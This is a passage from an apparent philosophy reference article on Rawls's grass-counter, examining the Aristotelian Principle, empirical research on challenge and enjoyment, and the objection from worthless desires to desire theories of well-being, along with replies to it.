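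Rawls also suggests that natural selection favoured creatures of whom the principle is true, but he does not treat this as a justification. He takes the principle to be a fact about human desires, and the practical question for him is how far to encourage the tendency and how to allow for it in planning a life. So he can use the principle to predict that most people in the grass-counter's position would prefer algebra, but not to tell the grass-counter that he ought to.

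### Whether the grass-counter is an exception

The man takes no pleasure in the difficult mathematical problems he solves. This goes against both claims, since he does not enjoy using his best-developed ability and prefers a much simpler activity. The qualification "other things equal" might allow for this, because he works for a fee, and clients and deadlines can spoil work that a person would otherwise enjoy. But counting is his *only* pleasure, so presumably he would not enjoy the same problems in his free time either.

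His counting is harder to classify. Rawls supposes that every activity belongs to some chain, because people can normally find a way to elaborate it, though he thinks this assumption is probably not essential. Grass-counting could be elaborated in many ways. The man could begin with square areas and go on to ovals and stars. He could learn to tell species of grass apart and keep a separate total for each, or recount a sample to estimate how many blades he misses. If he did these things with growing pleasure, he would be climbing a chain, and the principle would hold for his counting. The oddness of the hobby would not matter, because the principle does not favour any particular kind of activity.

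Rawls says that most of us tie our shoelaces in the plainest way because elaborating it would take time and energy from activities we prefer. A prisoner in a cell might invent intricate ways of doing his daily chores. The grass-counter is more like the prisoner, because on the basic plan described earlier he has 12 hours a day for counting and nothing he would rather do. If the Aristotelian Principle were true of him, he would very probably refine his methods. He is a clear exception to it only if he is content to count in the same plain way year after year.

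Rawls's stipulation that counting is the man's only pleasure also limits how complex the activities he enjoys could become. Estimating the number of missed blades takes statistics, so a man who came to love the estimates would be enjoying some mathematics. Whether that is a second pleasure depends on how broadly we describe "counting", which Rawls does not specify.

### Two ways of reading the principle

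Weithman (2010) says in *Why Political Liberalism?* that most readers place all the interest of the principle in the complexity claim. He calls this the Second Conjunct Reading. This reading is natural because the complexity claim helps explain, without relying on Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures, why people value the arts and demanding intellectual work. Weithman prefers what he calls the Two Conjunct Reading, on which the enjoyment claim matters in its own right. The complexity claim qualifies it by giving a condition under which the enjoyment is greater.

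Weithman draws three points from the enjoyment claim. Rawls makes two of them in a footnote, saying that pleasure does not always come from making up a deficiency and that exercising our natural powers is a leading human good. Weithman adds that we value some exercises of these powers *because* the powers are part of our nature. On this view, reasoning can be part of a person's good because human beings are reasoning creatures, even if the reasoning is not especially intricate.

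He supports this partly with an evolutionary argument. Creatures that must walk and reason to live would have an advantage if they enjoyed walking and reasoning. This is plausible, but it supports the first two points better than the third. We could have evolved a taste for running without caring whether running belongs to our nature.

How odd the grass-counter is depends on the reading. On the Second Conjunct Reading, he is odd because he prefers something simple to something complex, and he could stop being odd by taking up more and more intricate kinds of counting. On the Two Conjunct Reading, he would still be odd if he did, because he can reason and presumably can talk to people, as nearly everyone can, yet he enjoys neither. Weithman does not take Rawls to mean that we enjoy every exercise of our powers, so it would not be very surprising if a man disliked only mathematics, but it would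 be if he enjoyed only one activity.

Weithman focuses on Rawls's argument about stability, which was meant to show that people who grow up under just institutions would want to go on acting justly. He thinks the principle helps explain several desires that the argument depends on. One is the desire to live as a free and equal person, which Weithman understands as a wish to form and carry out all one's plans in a certain way. Another is the desire for friendship, which he follows Aristotle in treating as an activity that friends engage in together. A third is the desire to take part in forms of social life that draw on one's own and other people's talents. The companion effect also contributes, since young people who see admirable adults fill their roles well tend to adopt the ideals that go with those roles.

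The value of friendship is hard to explain if we read the Aristotelian Principle as being only about complexity. Some friendships are intricate, but two old friends who sit on a bench and say very little do not obviously get less from theirs.

### Self-respect

If the principle were false, Rawls would lose his explanation of why people value knowledge, beauty and friendship, as well as part of his account of self-respect. He defines self-respect as including a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out and confidence in one's ability to carry it out. He calls it perhaps the most important primary good and says that without it nothing may seem worth doing.

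Two circumstances support a person's conviction of his own worth: he has a rational plan that satisfies the Aristotelian Principle, and people he esteems and whose company he enjoys appreciate what he does. The companion effect connects the two, because other people are more likely to admire activities that display intricate and subtle talents.

The plain grass-counter lacks both supports, since his counting does not satisfy the Aristotelian Principle and his associates do not appreciate it. Rawls expects activities that fail to satisfy the principle to seem dull and flat to the person doing them. But that expectation comes from the principle itself, and this man does not find counting dull. The lack of appreciation is more serious. Rawls says we cannot stay convinced that our efforts are worthwhile unless our associates appreciate them, and the man's neighbours are ordinary people who admire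 difficult things. They might admire his mathematics, but his plan does not centre on it.

Rawls has a good answer for most people with unusual interests, who need only one association whose members value what they do, whatever its standards. A village chess club can support its members' self-respect as well as a national team can. This is one reason he thinks a just society need not rank its citizens' ways of life by their excellence. A grass-counting club might do the same for someone who liked counting in company, but Rawls's man enjoys nothing except the counting, so he would not enjoy the other members' company. This raises a problem that Rawls does not discuss. Either the man can do without the appreciation that Rawls thinks everyone needs, or his rational plan leaves him short of a primary good.

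Self-respect would remain a primary good even if the Aristotelian Principle were false, because people who think their plans worthless can hardly pursue them with pleasure. But Rawls would need a different explanation of how people acquire self-respect.

### The drive for competence

Rawls acknowledges in a footnote that he relied on the American psychologist Robert White. When White began writing about motivation, many psychologists explained behaviour by the removal of discomfort. Clark Hull, whose theory was dominant in the late 1930s and the 1940s, explained all motivation as the reduction of uncomfortable drives, according to *competence motivation*, an online introduction to White's idea. Psychoanalysts concentrated on sex and aggression. According to the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White*, White argued in a 1959 paper that competence is a fundamental human drive.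 He called the urge to have an effect on one's surroundings "effectance motivation".

Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) identify a forerunner of White in Robert Woodworth, who had emphasised behaviour connected simply to the "pleasure of being a cause".

This work supports the enjoyment claim, especially the point that people do not act only to make up deficiencies. It gives much less support to the complexity claim. A toddler who drops a spoon from a high chair for the tenth time seems to enjoy being a cause, although the activity is no more complex than it was the first time. The grass-counter does not fit White's idea very well either, because his counting does not change the lawn, though he may feel competent when he reaches the end of a square without losing his place.

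### Challenge and enjoyment

Most of the later experiments vary how difficult a task is, which differs from how complex it is. Counting 18,000 nearly identical blades of grass without a mistake is extremely difficult but hardly complex, while a grandmaster playing a beginner finds a complex task easy. So finding that people prefer difficult tasks, or easy ones, would neither establish nor refute the complexity claim.

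Much of this research concerns flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. He proposed that people are most likely to experience it when the challenge of a task matches their skill. *The challenge–skill balance and antecedents of flow* (2014) combined 28 studies and found that this balance was moderately related to flow and less strongly related to intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Both relationships were weaker at work and in education than elsewhere.

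These results may exaggerate the effect of balance. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, point out that all 28 studies relied on people's own reports of difficulty and skill. Some measured balance with the same questionnaire that measured flow, which makes a correlation almost inevitable. The wording is also a problem, since few people would call a task "too hard" and also say they enjoyed it most.

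Chess gives Rawls better support. In *The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities*, Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi (2012) found that internet chess players tended to enjoy a game more the more challenging they felt it was. Pursuit of Happiness' *Comprehensive review of each key study* gives the correlation as 0.68, which is high for this kind of research. Enjoyment could partly explain the reports of challenge, since players who were enjoying themselves may have been more inclined to describe the game as challenging. But the researchers also had the players' official ratings, and found that enjoyment was greatest against opponents rated higher, though not too much higher.

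A stronger opponent makes a player look further ahead and notice more, so this result bears more directly on complexity than most do. But it only compares harder and easier games of chess among people who had already chosen to play.

The second study in the same paper, which covered a wider range of activities, compared 1,145 observations of people pursuing a goal for its own sake with 1,860 of people pursuing one for some other reason, such as a test or an assignment. Challenge was more strongly associated with enjoyment when people pursued the goal for its own sake. Someone who solves problems only for a fee might therefore get little pleasure from their difficulty. This makes the grass-counter's indifference to his paid work less strange, but it doesn't explain his indifference to everything else.

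People might also enjoy a close contest because they do not know who will win. Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, manipulated how close the scores were in a competitive video game. Players enjoyed close games more, and suspense accounted for the effect. They felt most competent when they won by a wide margin, but they enjoyed those games less. This seems to count against the view that people enjoy games mainly because they enjoy being good at them. Rawls does mention anticipation and surprise among the attractions of complex activities, but activities that take no skill, such as tossing a coin, can also be suspenseful.

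### When the easy version is as enjoyable

Cutting and colleagues tried to control difficulty more precisely. They designed a board game in which each player competes with a computer opponent to collect coins. They programmed the opponent to aim for a 15-point loss in the easy condition, a draw in the balanced condition, and a 15-point win in the hard condition. The 311 paid participants each played two full games, then answered seven questions about enjoyment and could choose to play again.

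| Condition | Players who won | Mean enjoyment score | Players who chose to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 39.3 | 20% |
| Balanced | 12.8% | 38.2 | 29% |
| Hard | 5.9% | 37.5 | 30% |

The groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in choosing to play again, so chance could easily have produced the differences observed. People who lost nearly every game enjoyed it about as much as people who always won. Difficulty may still matter, since the game was new to the players and took only about seven minutes, and Cutting and colleagues suggest that its novelty may have hidden a smaller effect. But if more demanding contests were reliably more enjoyable, one would expect some sign of it here.

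*Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) reviews other research suggesting that people both value effort and avoid it. Children smile more after finishing a long and difficult word puzzle than after an easy one, but when game designers added bonus coins to an online game as an optional challenge, people played for less time. The children may have enjoyed *having solved* the puzzle more than solving it. Rawls's principle is about the pleasure of the activity itself, which is also the pleasure the grass-counter gets.

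Lomas and colleagues then ran their own experiments with a game in which players try to hit ships and submarines by estimating positions on a number line. Most of the play took place during school hours. In the first experiment, which covered 10,478 sessions, they varied the size of the target. With the smallest targets, players hit 29 per cent of the time and made 12.6 estimates on average before stopping. With the largest, they hit 63 per cent of the time and made 17.0 estimates. In a second experiment, with about 70,000 subjects and a much wider range of difficulty, people again played longer when the game was easier in almost every case.

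This only appears to contradict Rawls, because a larger target does not make the task simpler. The player still has to estimate a position on a line, and average accuracy was between 79 and 80 per cent whatever the size of the target. The players who stayed longer used the same skill about as well as the others did, but they saw more explosions and collected more gold stars. The experiment shows that children like to succeed, which Rawls has no reason to deny.

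Another finding is harder to reconcile with Rawls's view that we put up with the strain of learning because past success leads us to expect greater enjoyment from greater skill. The versions of the game that people played longest were also the ones in which they learned most slowly.

Later experiments with an online educational game suggest that the most motivating level of difficulty depends on whether players choose it themselves. *Is difficulty overrated?* reports that in the first experiment, which covered 10,472 play sessions, players who could choose their own level were most motivated by moderately difficult ones. When the researchers assigned the level without telling players, the easiest was the most motivating. This supports Rawls somewhat, because his principle concerns what people prefer when they can do either of two things. But the players who picked a moderate level may simply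 have been keener on the game or better at it.

The same work separated difficulty from novelty and suspense, two other attractions that Rawls attributes to complex activities. In an experiment with 5,065 play sessions, moderate novelty was more motivating than either very little or a great deal. In another with 6,511 sessions, suspense made close games more motivating. Perhaps people who prefer chess to checkers want novelty and suspense, and tolerate the complexity because it provides them. Rawls could accept this, since he does not insist on any one explanation of the principle, but he would have to admit that a simple activity with enough novelty and suspense might be just as appealing.

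None of these experiments tests the complexity claim directly. To test it, researchers would need to find people who play chess and checkers equally well, give them equally strong opponents in both games, and let them choose freely between the two with nothing to gain from either. Without such controls, the principle is difficult to refute, because if people choose the simpler activity, a defender can always say that the strain of the complex one outweighed its pleasures.

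### Whether pleasure grows with practice

Rawls's other comparison, between the beginner and the same person after practice, is easier to test. *Flow Experiences During Visuomotor Skill Acquisition* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly played a high-speed steering game. The game became harder as they improved, so the balance between challenge and skill stayed roughly constant. On average they rated their flow at 5.1 out of 7, and their ratings did not reliably rise as they got faster from session to session.

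If flow is a fair guide to enjoyment, this counts against the idea that people enjoy an activity more simply because they have become better at it. It fits better with a weaker claim, that an activity can stay absorbing as long as it keeps getting harder. Plain grass-counting stops getting harder once the counter has learned to keep his place, and most people would by then be looking for something else to do.

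## The objection that counting grass does him no good

Rawls expected some readers to doubt the Aristotelian Principle, but many later philosophers instead doubted his conclusion that counting grass is good for the man. They think it plainly isn't, and they use the case to argue against theories on which a person's good depends on what that person wants. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, calls this the problem of worthless desires.

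### The argument

The objection is easiest to make against the simple desire theory, on which getting the things we want for their own sake is good for us. As Heathwood notes, most desire theorists add that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good. The objection can be set out in five steps.

1. If the simple desire theory is true, a person benefits whenever he gets something he wants for its own sake.
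2. The grass-counter wants to count blades of grass for its own sake, and he does count them.
3. So, if the theory is true, counting benefits him.
4. Counting blades of grass benefits no one in itself.
5. So the theory is false.

A critic who accepts the fourth step can still agree that counting is useful to the man, perhaps because it keeps him in the fresh air or distracts him from a toothache.

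A desire theorist has to accept the first three steps, so the dispute is about the fourth. The theory also goes further than the third step. It implies that the man is doing extremely well, because counting is what he wants most and he does it for 12 hours a day on the schedule invented earlier.

Rawls does not hold the simple theory, but a critic can adapt the argument to him by replacing "wants" with "would want after careful and fully informed reflection". A man who cares only about enjoyment, and who can enjoy only counting, would probably still choose to count after such reflection.

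A desire theorist could also make the weaker claim that wanting something creates a *presumption* that it is good for us, which other facts may defeat. Bruckner defends a theory of this kind, but he points out that critics intend their examples to refute even the presumption. They see no reason to think that counting grass is beneficial, even before we consider any drawbacks.

### Icicles and lint

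Kraut (1994), in *Desire and the Human Good*, argues that modern theories of well-being are too accepting of the desires people happen to have. He thinks a successful theory must give us some way to judge whether a desire is worth satisfying. He says ancient and medieval accounts of the human good did better at this, although they seem too narrow.

Kraut describes a man whose project is to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut says, in a passage Bruckner quotes, that we "fail to see why it is worth his while to undertake this project". The project takes aim and effort and has a deadline, so the man can do well or badly at it. If it is worthless, that cannot be because it is too easy or because he has no chance to succeed.

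The example has a weakness, though. Most people can imagine enjoying ten minutes of knocking down icicles, and might well say it did them good, but making a project of it seems strange. We may therefore be reacting to how much of his life the man gives to icicles, which would not show that knocking them down has no value for him.

In 2008, David Brink gave the example of "someone devoted to collecting lint". He complains that the desire theory makes satisfying desires important "without in any way constraining the content of desire". The counted grass is mowed and the icicles melt, but the lint collector's heap keeps growing, so a lasting result is evidently not enough to make a project worthwhile.

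Lint collecting also resembles stamp collecting, which nobody finds baffling. A stamp collector searches, sorts and stores in much the same way, so anyone who approves of collecting stamps but not lint must be objecting to the lint itself, which is what Brink means by the content of a desire. The critic should then explain the difference between stamps and lint. Stamps, unlike lint, have pictures and a history, and other people collect them. But a critic who cites these attractions is already relying on ideas about beauty, knowledge and company that the desire theory leaves out.

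Susan Wolf's example of making handwritten copies of *War and Peace* suggests that a worthwhile object is not enough either. The novel is great, but copying it out adds nothing to it.

### Pointless desires and distant ones

Philosophers often discuss the grass-counter alongside another problem for the desire theory, which needs a different solution. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger was cured. If every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it, the cure made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

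The stranger's recovery does not affect Parfit's life, though there is nothing wrong with wanting it. Counting grass does fill the grass-counter's days, but it does not seem worth wanting. The philosopher James Griffin described the first problem in general terms, writing that "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects have nothing to do with our own well-being.

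Restrictions meant to exclude desires about distant matters do not exclude the grass-counter's desire. Parfit considers a view he calls the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about his own life. It excludes the desire for the stranger's cure, but the grass-counter's desire to spend his life counting grass is clearly about his own life. Barrett would count only what a person wants for his own sake, rather than for the sake of a child or a stranger. The grass-counter presumably wants to count grass for his own sake, so his desire passes this test as well.

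Requiring a person to be fully informed might remove some pointless desires, but a fully informed person could still have distant ones, such as wanting the stranger to recover. Barrett separates the two problems with the example of wanting exactly 92 friends. This desire is not distant, because friends are central to most people's lives, but there seems to be no point in having that exact number.

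A desire can be both pointless and remote from a person's life. Suppose the man wanted a lawn in another country, which he would never see or hear about, to have an even number of blades. A critic could deny that he benefits when this desire is satisfied because the lawn is so remote from his life, and the example would not show whether pointlessness alone rules out a benefit. To isolate the objection from worthless desires, we have to suppose that the man wants to do the counting himself.

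### What Parfit, Griffin and Arneson conclude

Parfit's grass-counter knows he could make great progress in some especially useful part of applied mathematics but prefers to go on counting. Parfit does not mention Rawls's stipulation that the man can enjoy nothing else. He observes that, on the Success Theory, counting grass could be better for this man than achieving great and useful results.

Someone could find this comparison between two lives unacceptable and still believe that counting does the man some good. Parfit's conclusion is also more cautious than people sometimes suggest. He says that we "may be unable to accept" what the Success Theory implies about such cases, and he declines to choose among the main theories of well-being.

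Rawls took the idea of informed desire from Sidgwick. Parfit reports that the case against this idea persuaded Sidgwick to reject it, which people who quote his account seldom notice. Sidgwick thought that we have good reason to want some things and not others, so he decided that a person's ultimate good is what that person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. Rawls wanted a definition that did not rely on judgments about what we have reason to want, so he kept the informed-desire account.

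A desire theorist might refuse to answer for the grass-counter because he is imaginary. Parfit thinks this is inadequate, because if what a man most wanted could be bad for him in some imaginary case, the theory is wrong there even if the case never arises. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, by contrast, allows critics to use a case only if they have good evidence that it could occur in a world relevantly like ours. Rawls called his own case fanciful, so it might well fail this test.

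The objection does not depend on the grass-counter, because the article also points to real people who want money or fame for its own sake. Neither seems good for a person in itself, and someone who loves money may already know all the relevant facts about it. These examples are more realistic than the grass-counter but less clear, since it is less obvious that fame does nothing for a person who has always longed for it.

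Parfit suggests a way to exclude some worthless desires. He imagines a drug that makes a person wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, he will never run out, and he would rather not be addicted. If we judge his life by adding up his satisfied desires, the drug makes it go better. Parfit finds this implausible and proposes that we count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole.

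A compulsion to count grass could work in the same way. Suppose a man's urge to count has a strength of 10 each day, and his frustrated wish to be rid of the urge has a strength of 3. Subtracting the second from the first gives him a net benefit of 7 a day. If only his global preference matters, counting does not benefit him, because he would prefer a life without it. But the man in Rawls's example would choose the counting life as a whole, so counting still benefits him under Parfit's restriction.

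Heathwood lists Griffin, along with Kraut, among the many writers who regard defective desires as a decisive objection to theories based on what people actually want, and Griffin himself calls the objection "overwhelming". But Heathwood's list covers several kinds of defective desire, and Griffin still tied a person's good to desire. He held that a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies informed desires, which a person forms by appreciating what their objects are like. So for Griffin it matters whether the grass-counter would still want to count once he properly appreciated what counting was like. Bruckner places Richard Arneson with Brink and Kraut, who think that desires like the grass-counter's refute the desire theory.

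### What rival theories imply

Objective theories hold that some things benefit a person and others do not, whatever that person wants. Most versions list the things that do. Parfit suggests that the list might include rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty. Other philosophers would add friendship, health and accomplishment. Rawls mentions no friends or children in the grass-counter's life, and the man learns only how many blades of grass he has counted, totals that are soon out of date.

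He does have something on the list, though, because he solves difficult mathematical problems. This is rational activity that uses a highly developed ability. He does it only for the money, but on an objective theory that should not matter. The theory therefore has the surprising implication that two hours of work he does not enjoy may do him more good than 12 hours of counting grass.

Many objective-list theories count pleasure as good for people in itself. On these theories, the man benefits from his pleasure in counting, so their defenders cannot use the original grass-counter to show that satisfying a pointless desire brings no benefit. They can still say that his life is a poor one because it contains so few of the goods on the list.

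Perfectionists explain a person's good by appeal to human nature, so they think that living well means living well as a human being. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, classes Kraut's later work as perfectionist. Kraut came to believe that human beings flourish by developing and exercising their natural powers. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle also concerns the exercise of people's abilities, but it describes what people enjoy and does not imply that someone who is an exception to it is worse off. For a perfectionist, the grass-counter is worse off because he leaves his capacities for affection and companionship largely unused.

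Rawls stipulates that the man's nature is to enjoy counting and nothing else, which makes this judgment harder, because the man could claim to be fulfilling his nature. The perfectionist has to reply that the nature that matters is the one he shares with other people. A desire theorist will then ask why falling short of a human standard should be bad *for him* if he has never wanted to meet it and would get nothing from doing so.

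Hybrid theorists hold that something is good for a person only if it is worthwhile and the person wants it. In the version Parfit sketches, a person's good consists in engaging in things such as knowledge, rational activity and mutual love, and strongly wanting to do so. Either part without the other would have little or no value. Counting grass is not worthwhile, even though the grass-counter wants to do it. He also does mathematics, which may be worthwhile, but he does not want to do it for its own sake. On this theory, almost nothing in his life does him any good.

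Other hybrid theories are less severe. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* proposes that a basic good, such as friendship or health, becomes part of a person's well-being if he desires it. If pleasure is a basic good and the grass-counter wants it, he can benefit from counting as an instance of pleasure, even if counting is not worthwhile in itself.

Hedonists agree with Rawls that counting grass is good for the man, because he enjoys it. But they think it is good for him only because of the pleasure it gives him, so a pill that gave him the same pleasure would do just as well. Miscounting every lawn for twenty years would not matter either, as long as he never found out. On the Success Theory it would matter a great deal, assuming he wanted his totals to be right.

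Parfit thinks that hedonists are in a stronger position than other desire theorists on strange desires, at least if they hold what he calls Preference-Hedonism. On this view, an experience is pleasant or painful because of whether the person wants it while having it. Parfit mentions drugs that apparently leave patients' sensations unchanged but stop them from disliking the sensations. We would regard such a drug as an effective painkiller, which suggests that a pain is bad because we dislike it. If so, it is natural to let each person's likes and dislikes, however bizarre they seem to us, settle which experiences are good for him, but less natural to let his wants settle which achievements are.

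### Three versions of the man

Critics of the desire theory tend to describe the grass-counter briefly, and readers fill in the rest differently. He could be any of these people:

- The *limited* counter enjoys counting and could enjoy nothing else. This is Rawls's original case.
- The *versatile* counter enjoys counting but could also come to enjoy friendship, music or mathematics.
- The *joyless* counter wants to count for its own sake and gets no enjoyment from it.

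We should distinguish three claims the critic might make. "Bad for him" means that counting makes him worse off than if it had contributed nothing to his life. "No good for him" means that it contributes nothing, which is the fourth step of the argument. "Less good than another life he could have had" is compatible with counting doing him a lot of good. Similarly, the man earns $50 an hour from mathematics. If another client would have paid him $80, he chose the worse job but still earned $50 an hour.

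| Theory | Limited counter | Versatile counter | Joyless counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple desire theory | Good for him | Good for him, though another life might be better | Good for him |
| Hedonism | Good for him | Good for him, but a more enjoyable life would be better | No good for him |
| Objective list that includes pleasure | Good for him, in an otherwise poor life | Good for him, but less good than a richer life | No good for him, unless it counts as an accomplishment |
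| Parfit's hybrid | Little or no good for him | Little or no good for him | No good for him |

The fourth step is hardest to defend for the limited counter. He seems better off on an afternoon when he enjoys counting than on one when a cold spoils his pleasure and he counts just as many blades. A critic who maintains that counting does him no good even when he enjoys it has to say that enjoying something pointless adds nothing to a person's life, and most of us would not say this about ten minutes with the icicles. It is even harder to argue that counting is bad for him, because he has nothing better to do with the time.

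The critic can say that the versatile counter could have had friends and enjoyed them, but spent those years counting grass instead. This shows only that another life would have been better for him, and a desire theorist may be able to agree. Parfit explains how, using a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Someone who goes to the party might be mildly glad that he did and never regret it, although he would have been *very* glad if he had stayed in and read the play. To compare the evenings, we should consider the preferences he would have had in each. Similarly, the versatile counter could be content all his life, even though he would have had a better life if he had formed stronger desires and satisfied them.

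This answer has an awkward consequence. Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a drug that will gradually make you want them. If we judge each life by the desires you would have in it, and the new life satisfies far more of them, you would be better off accepting. Heathwood accepts this conclusion, though he says he would turn the offer down. If the new career were counting grass, many more people would find the conclusion hard to accept. A desire theorist can use this method to say that the versatile counter should have had friends, but it also implies that a drug could benefit a happy person by turning her into a grass-counter, if it gave her a strong enough desire to count.

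The critic's case is strongest when the counter is joyless, because we can't suppose that he benefits from the pleasure. Parfit repeats Griffin's example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think clearly in torment than be confused and euphoric. We may well believe that Freud's life went better for it. We can compare him with a man who refuses painkillers so that he can keep an accurate count of the grass on a lawn. This man wants to count as much as Freud wanted to think, and he suffers as much, but we are much less tempted to say that his life goes better for it. This suggests that our judgment about Freud depended partly on the value of thinking, not just on how strongly he wanted to do it.

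The joyless counter may not be possible. Heathwood finds it hard to imagine a person who strongly wants something, knows it is happening, goes on wanting it while it happens, and gets no pleasure from it. He raises this doubt about Parfit's drug, but it applies equally well to counting. The doubt is weaker if the man is suffering, because pain might drown out any satisfaction he would otherwise feel. He might also want the total and not the experience of counting, as a tired walker may want to reach the end of a trail without enjoying the last ten miles.

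### Goods that would leave him cold

The obvious reply to anyone who recommends friendship and knowledge to the limited counter is that he would sit through dinners and lectures without interest, wanting to get back to the lawn. Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, holds that nothing is good for a person in itself unless it connects with something that would appeal to that person if they thought clearly and knew the facts. Bruckner calls this requirement the necessity of resonance. Parfit asks whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor had the slightest desire for it to continue. Many people answer that it would not.

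Objectivists can point out that we often tell people that something is good for them whether they like it or not. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* replies that we usually say this about means. A patient may hate taking medicine but want to be healthy, and an athlete may hate training but want to do well. Dinner parties could be good in this way for the versatile counter, if he would eventually learn to enjoy them, but not for the limited counter, who would never learn to.

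Health is a better example for the objectivist. The grass-counter may care about his health only because it lets him go on counting. Suppose he went deaf but did not mind, and his counting and income were unaffected. Objectivists will say he is still worse off. Many readers would agree, though perhaps because they are thinking of the conversation and music they themselves would miss. It is harder to be confident that deafness would make a man worse off if he could never have enjoyed either.

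An objectivist could also deny that the man is fully informed. As Parfit explains, an objectivist may hold that the most relevant facts about a life include facts about what is good or bad for us, and that anyone who knew them would want the good things. The grass-counter's indifference to friendship would then show that he didn't understand something. Desire theorists will not accept this, because they count only facts that involve no value judgment. The limited counter is also a difficulty for the objectivist's reply, because he might sincerely believe that friendship was good for people, himself included, and still feel nothing when a friend came to visit.

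Even if friendship can do nothing for a man who is indifferent to it, counting may still do him no good. The reply shows at most that a person must want or enjoy something to benefit from it, while the critic claimed that wanting something is not *enough*. Parfit warns against a similar mistake by some hedonists, who conclude that all the value of knowledge and love comes from enjoyment because both seem worthless without it. But the value of a whole may not be the sum of the values of its parts, and enjoyment of something pointless might be worthless too.

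If both sides are right, nothing could make the limited counter's life go better, not even an afternoon he thoroughly enjoyed. Friendship would do him no good because he could not enjoy it, and counting does him no good because it is not worth doing. This is hard to believe, but a critic of the simple desire theory does not have to say it. The theory also implies that the grass-counter is doing just as well as a woman who is close to her children, if she wants that as strongly as he wants to count. A critic can admit that counting does him some good but deny that it does him as much good as being close to her children does her. This premise is weaker than the claim that counting benefits no one, but if true, it still refutes the theory. Hedonists will not be persuaded if the two people enjoy their lives equally, but anyone who thinks it matters what a person enjoys has reason to prefer this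 version of the objection.

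## Replies from those who tie a person's good to desire

A desire theorist can answer the critics by accepting that counting grass benefits anyone who wants to do it. Alternatively, the theorist can explain why satisfying some desires does not benefit a person, and then ask whether the grass-counter's desire is one of them. Either way, the theorist should be able to explain why so many thoughtful people see no benefit in counting grass.

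### Counting every desire

In *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, Lukas (2010) makes no concessions to the critics and defends a theory on which every desire counts, whatever it is about and whether or not the person ever learns the outcome. On this theory, how well a life goes is the total strength of the person's satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones.

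Lukas is mainly concerned with desires about remote matters. One of his examples is a desire that the number of atoms in the universe be prime, and he accepts that its satisfaction would be good for him. He thinks this sounds absurd because it is "just one measly desire" (quoted in Bruckner) among a vast number, so its effect on his well-being as a whole is small enough for people to overlook.

This explanation works well for an office worker who would quite like to count the grass in a window box. Suppose her satisfied desires have a total strength of 1,000 and her frustrated desires a total of 400, which puts her well-being at 600. If the wish to count the grass has a strength of 2, satisfying it raises her well-being to 602, a gain someone could easily miss.

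Bruckner objects that Lukas's explanation fails when the desire is central to a person's life. The grass-counter's desire to count might have a strength of 90, while his desires for food, sleep and everything else have a combined strength of 10. If he satisfies them all, counting accounts for 90 per cent of his well-being. Nobody could overlook a benefit that large, so Lukas cannot explain why critics deny the benefit by saying that it is small.

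Bruckner's objection defeats Lukas's explanation of the critics' mistake but not his theory. Lukas can still say that the man is doing very well and that the critics are wrong, but he needs another explanation of their mistake, and his theory suggests one. He holds that the stranger's recovery *together with* Parfit's desire for it benefits Parfit, while the recovery alone does not. Similarly, a critic who looks at a sheet of totals and asks what good they are has left out the man's desire to produce them. But a critic can take the desire into account and still see no benefit.

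Lukas has a positive reason to count so many desires. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they all despise him. Many of us think he would be better off with real love and respect. Hedonists have trouble explaining this, but desire theorists can do so easily, since the man wants to be loved and not merely to feel loved.

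Lukas also doubts that anyone can exclude the unwanted desires without causing further problems. Griffin suggested that a desire matters when its object is one of a person's central aims. Lukas replies that it is hard to say which aims are central. The strength of a desire doesn't show whether its object is an aim, because he intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit, and that is not an aim of his. Griffin's suggestion might exclude the office worker's passing wish, but it would not exclude the grass-counter's desire, because counting grass is as central to the grass-counter's life as an aim could be. Mariqueo-Russell, in a dissertation at Birkbeck, University of London, likewise argues that quirky desires give us no reason to restrict the theory.

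### Other kinds of value

Chris Heathwood suggested a different diagnosis in his 2005 article *The Problem of Defective Desires*. Bruckner reports that Heathwood considered but did not finally endorse a largely unrestricted desire theory, and that he answered the problem of what he called pointless desires by distinguishing what is good for a person from other kinds of value. Bruckner makes the same reply. A giant ball of string may have much less aesthetic value than a beautiful pot, and counting grass is morally less good than helping to build houses for people who need them, but neither comparison shows that the string-collector or the grass-counter gets no benefit from his hobby.

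Some people who call counting grass worthless are probably confusing well-being with usefulness or beauty. Asked what is wrong with it, they may say that it helps nobody or leaves nothing behind, but neither is a complaint about the man's own well-being. Kraut and Brink are unlikely to have simply made this mistake, because they offered the icicle and lint examples as objections to a theory of well-being.

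### Wanting and being drawn

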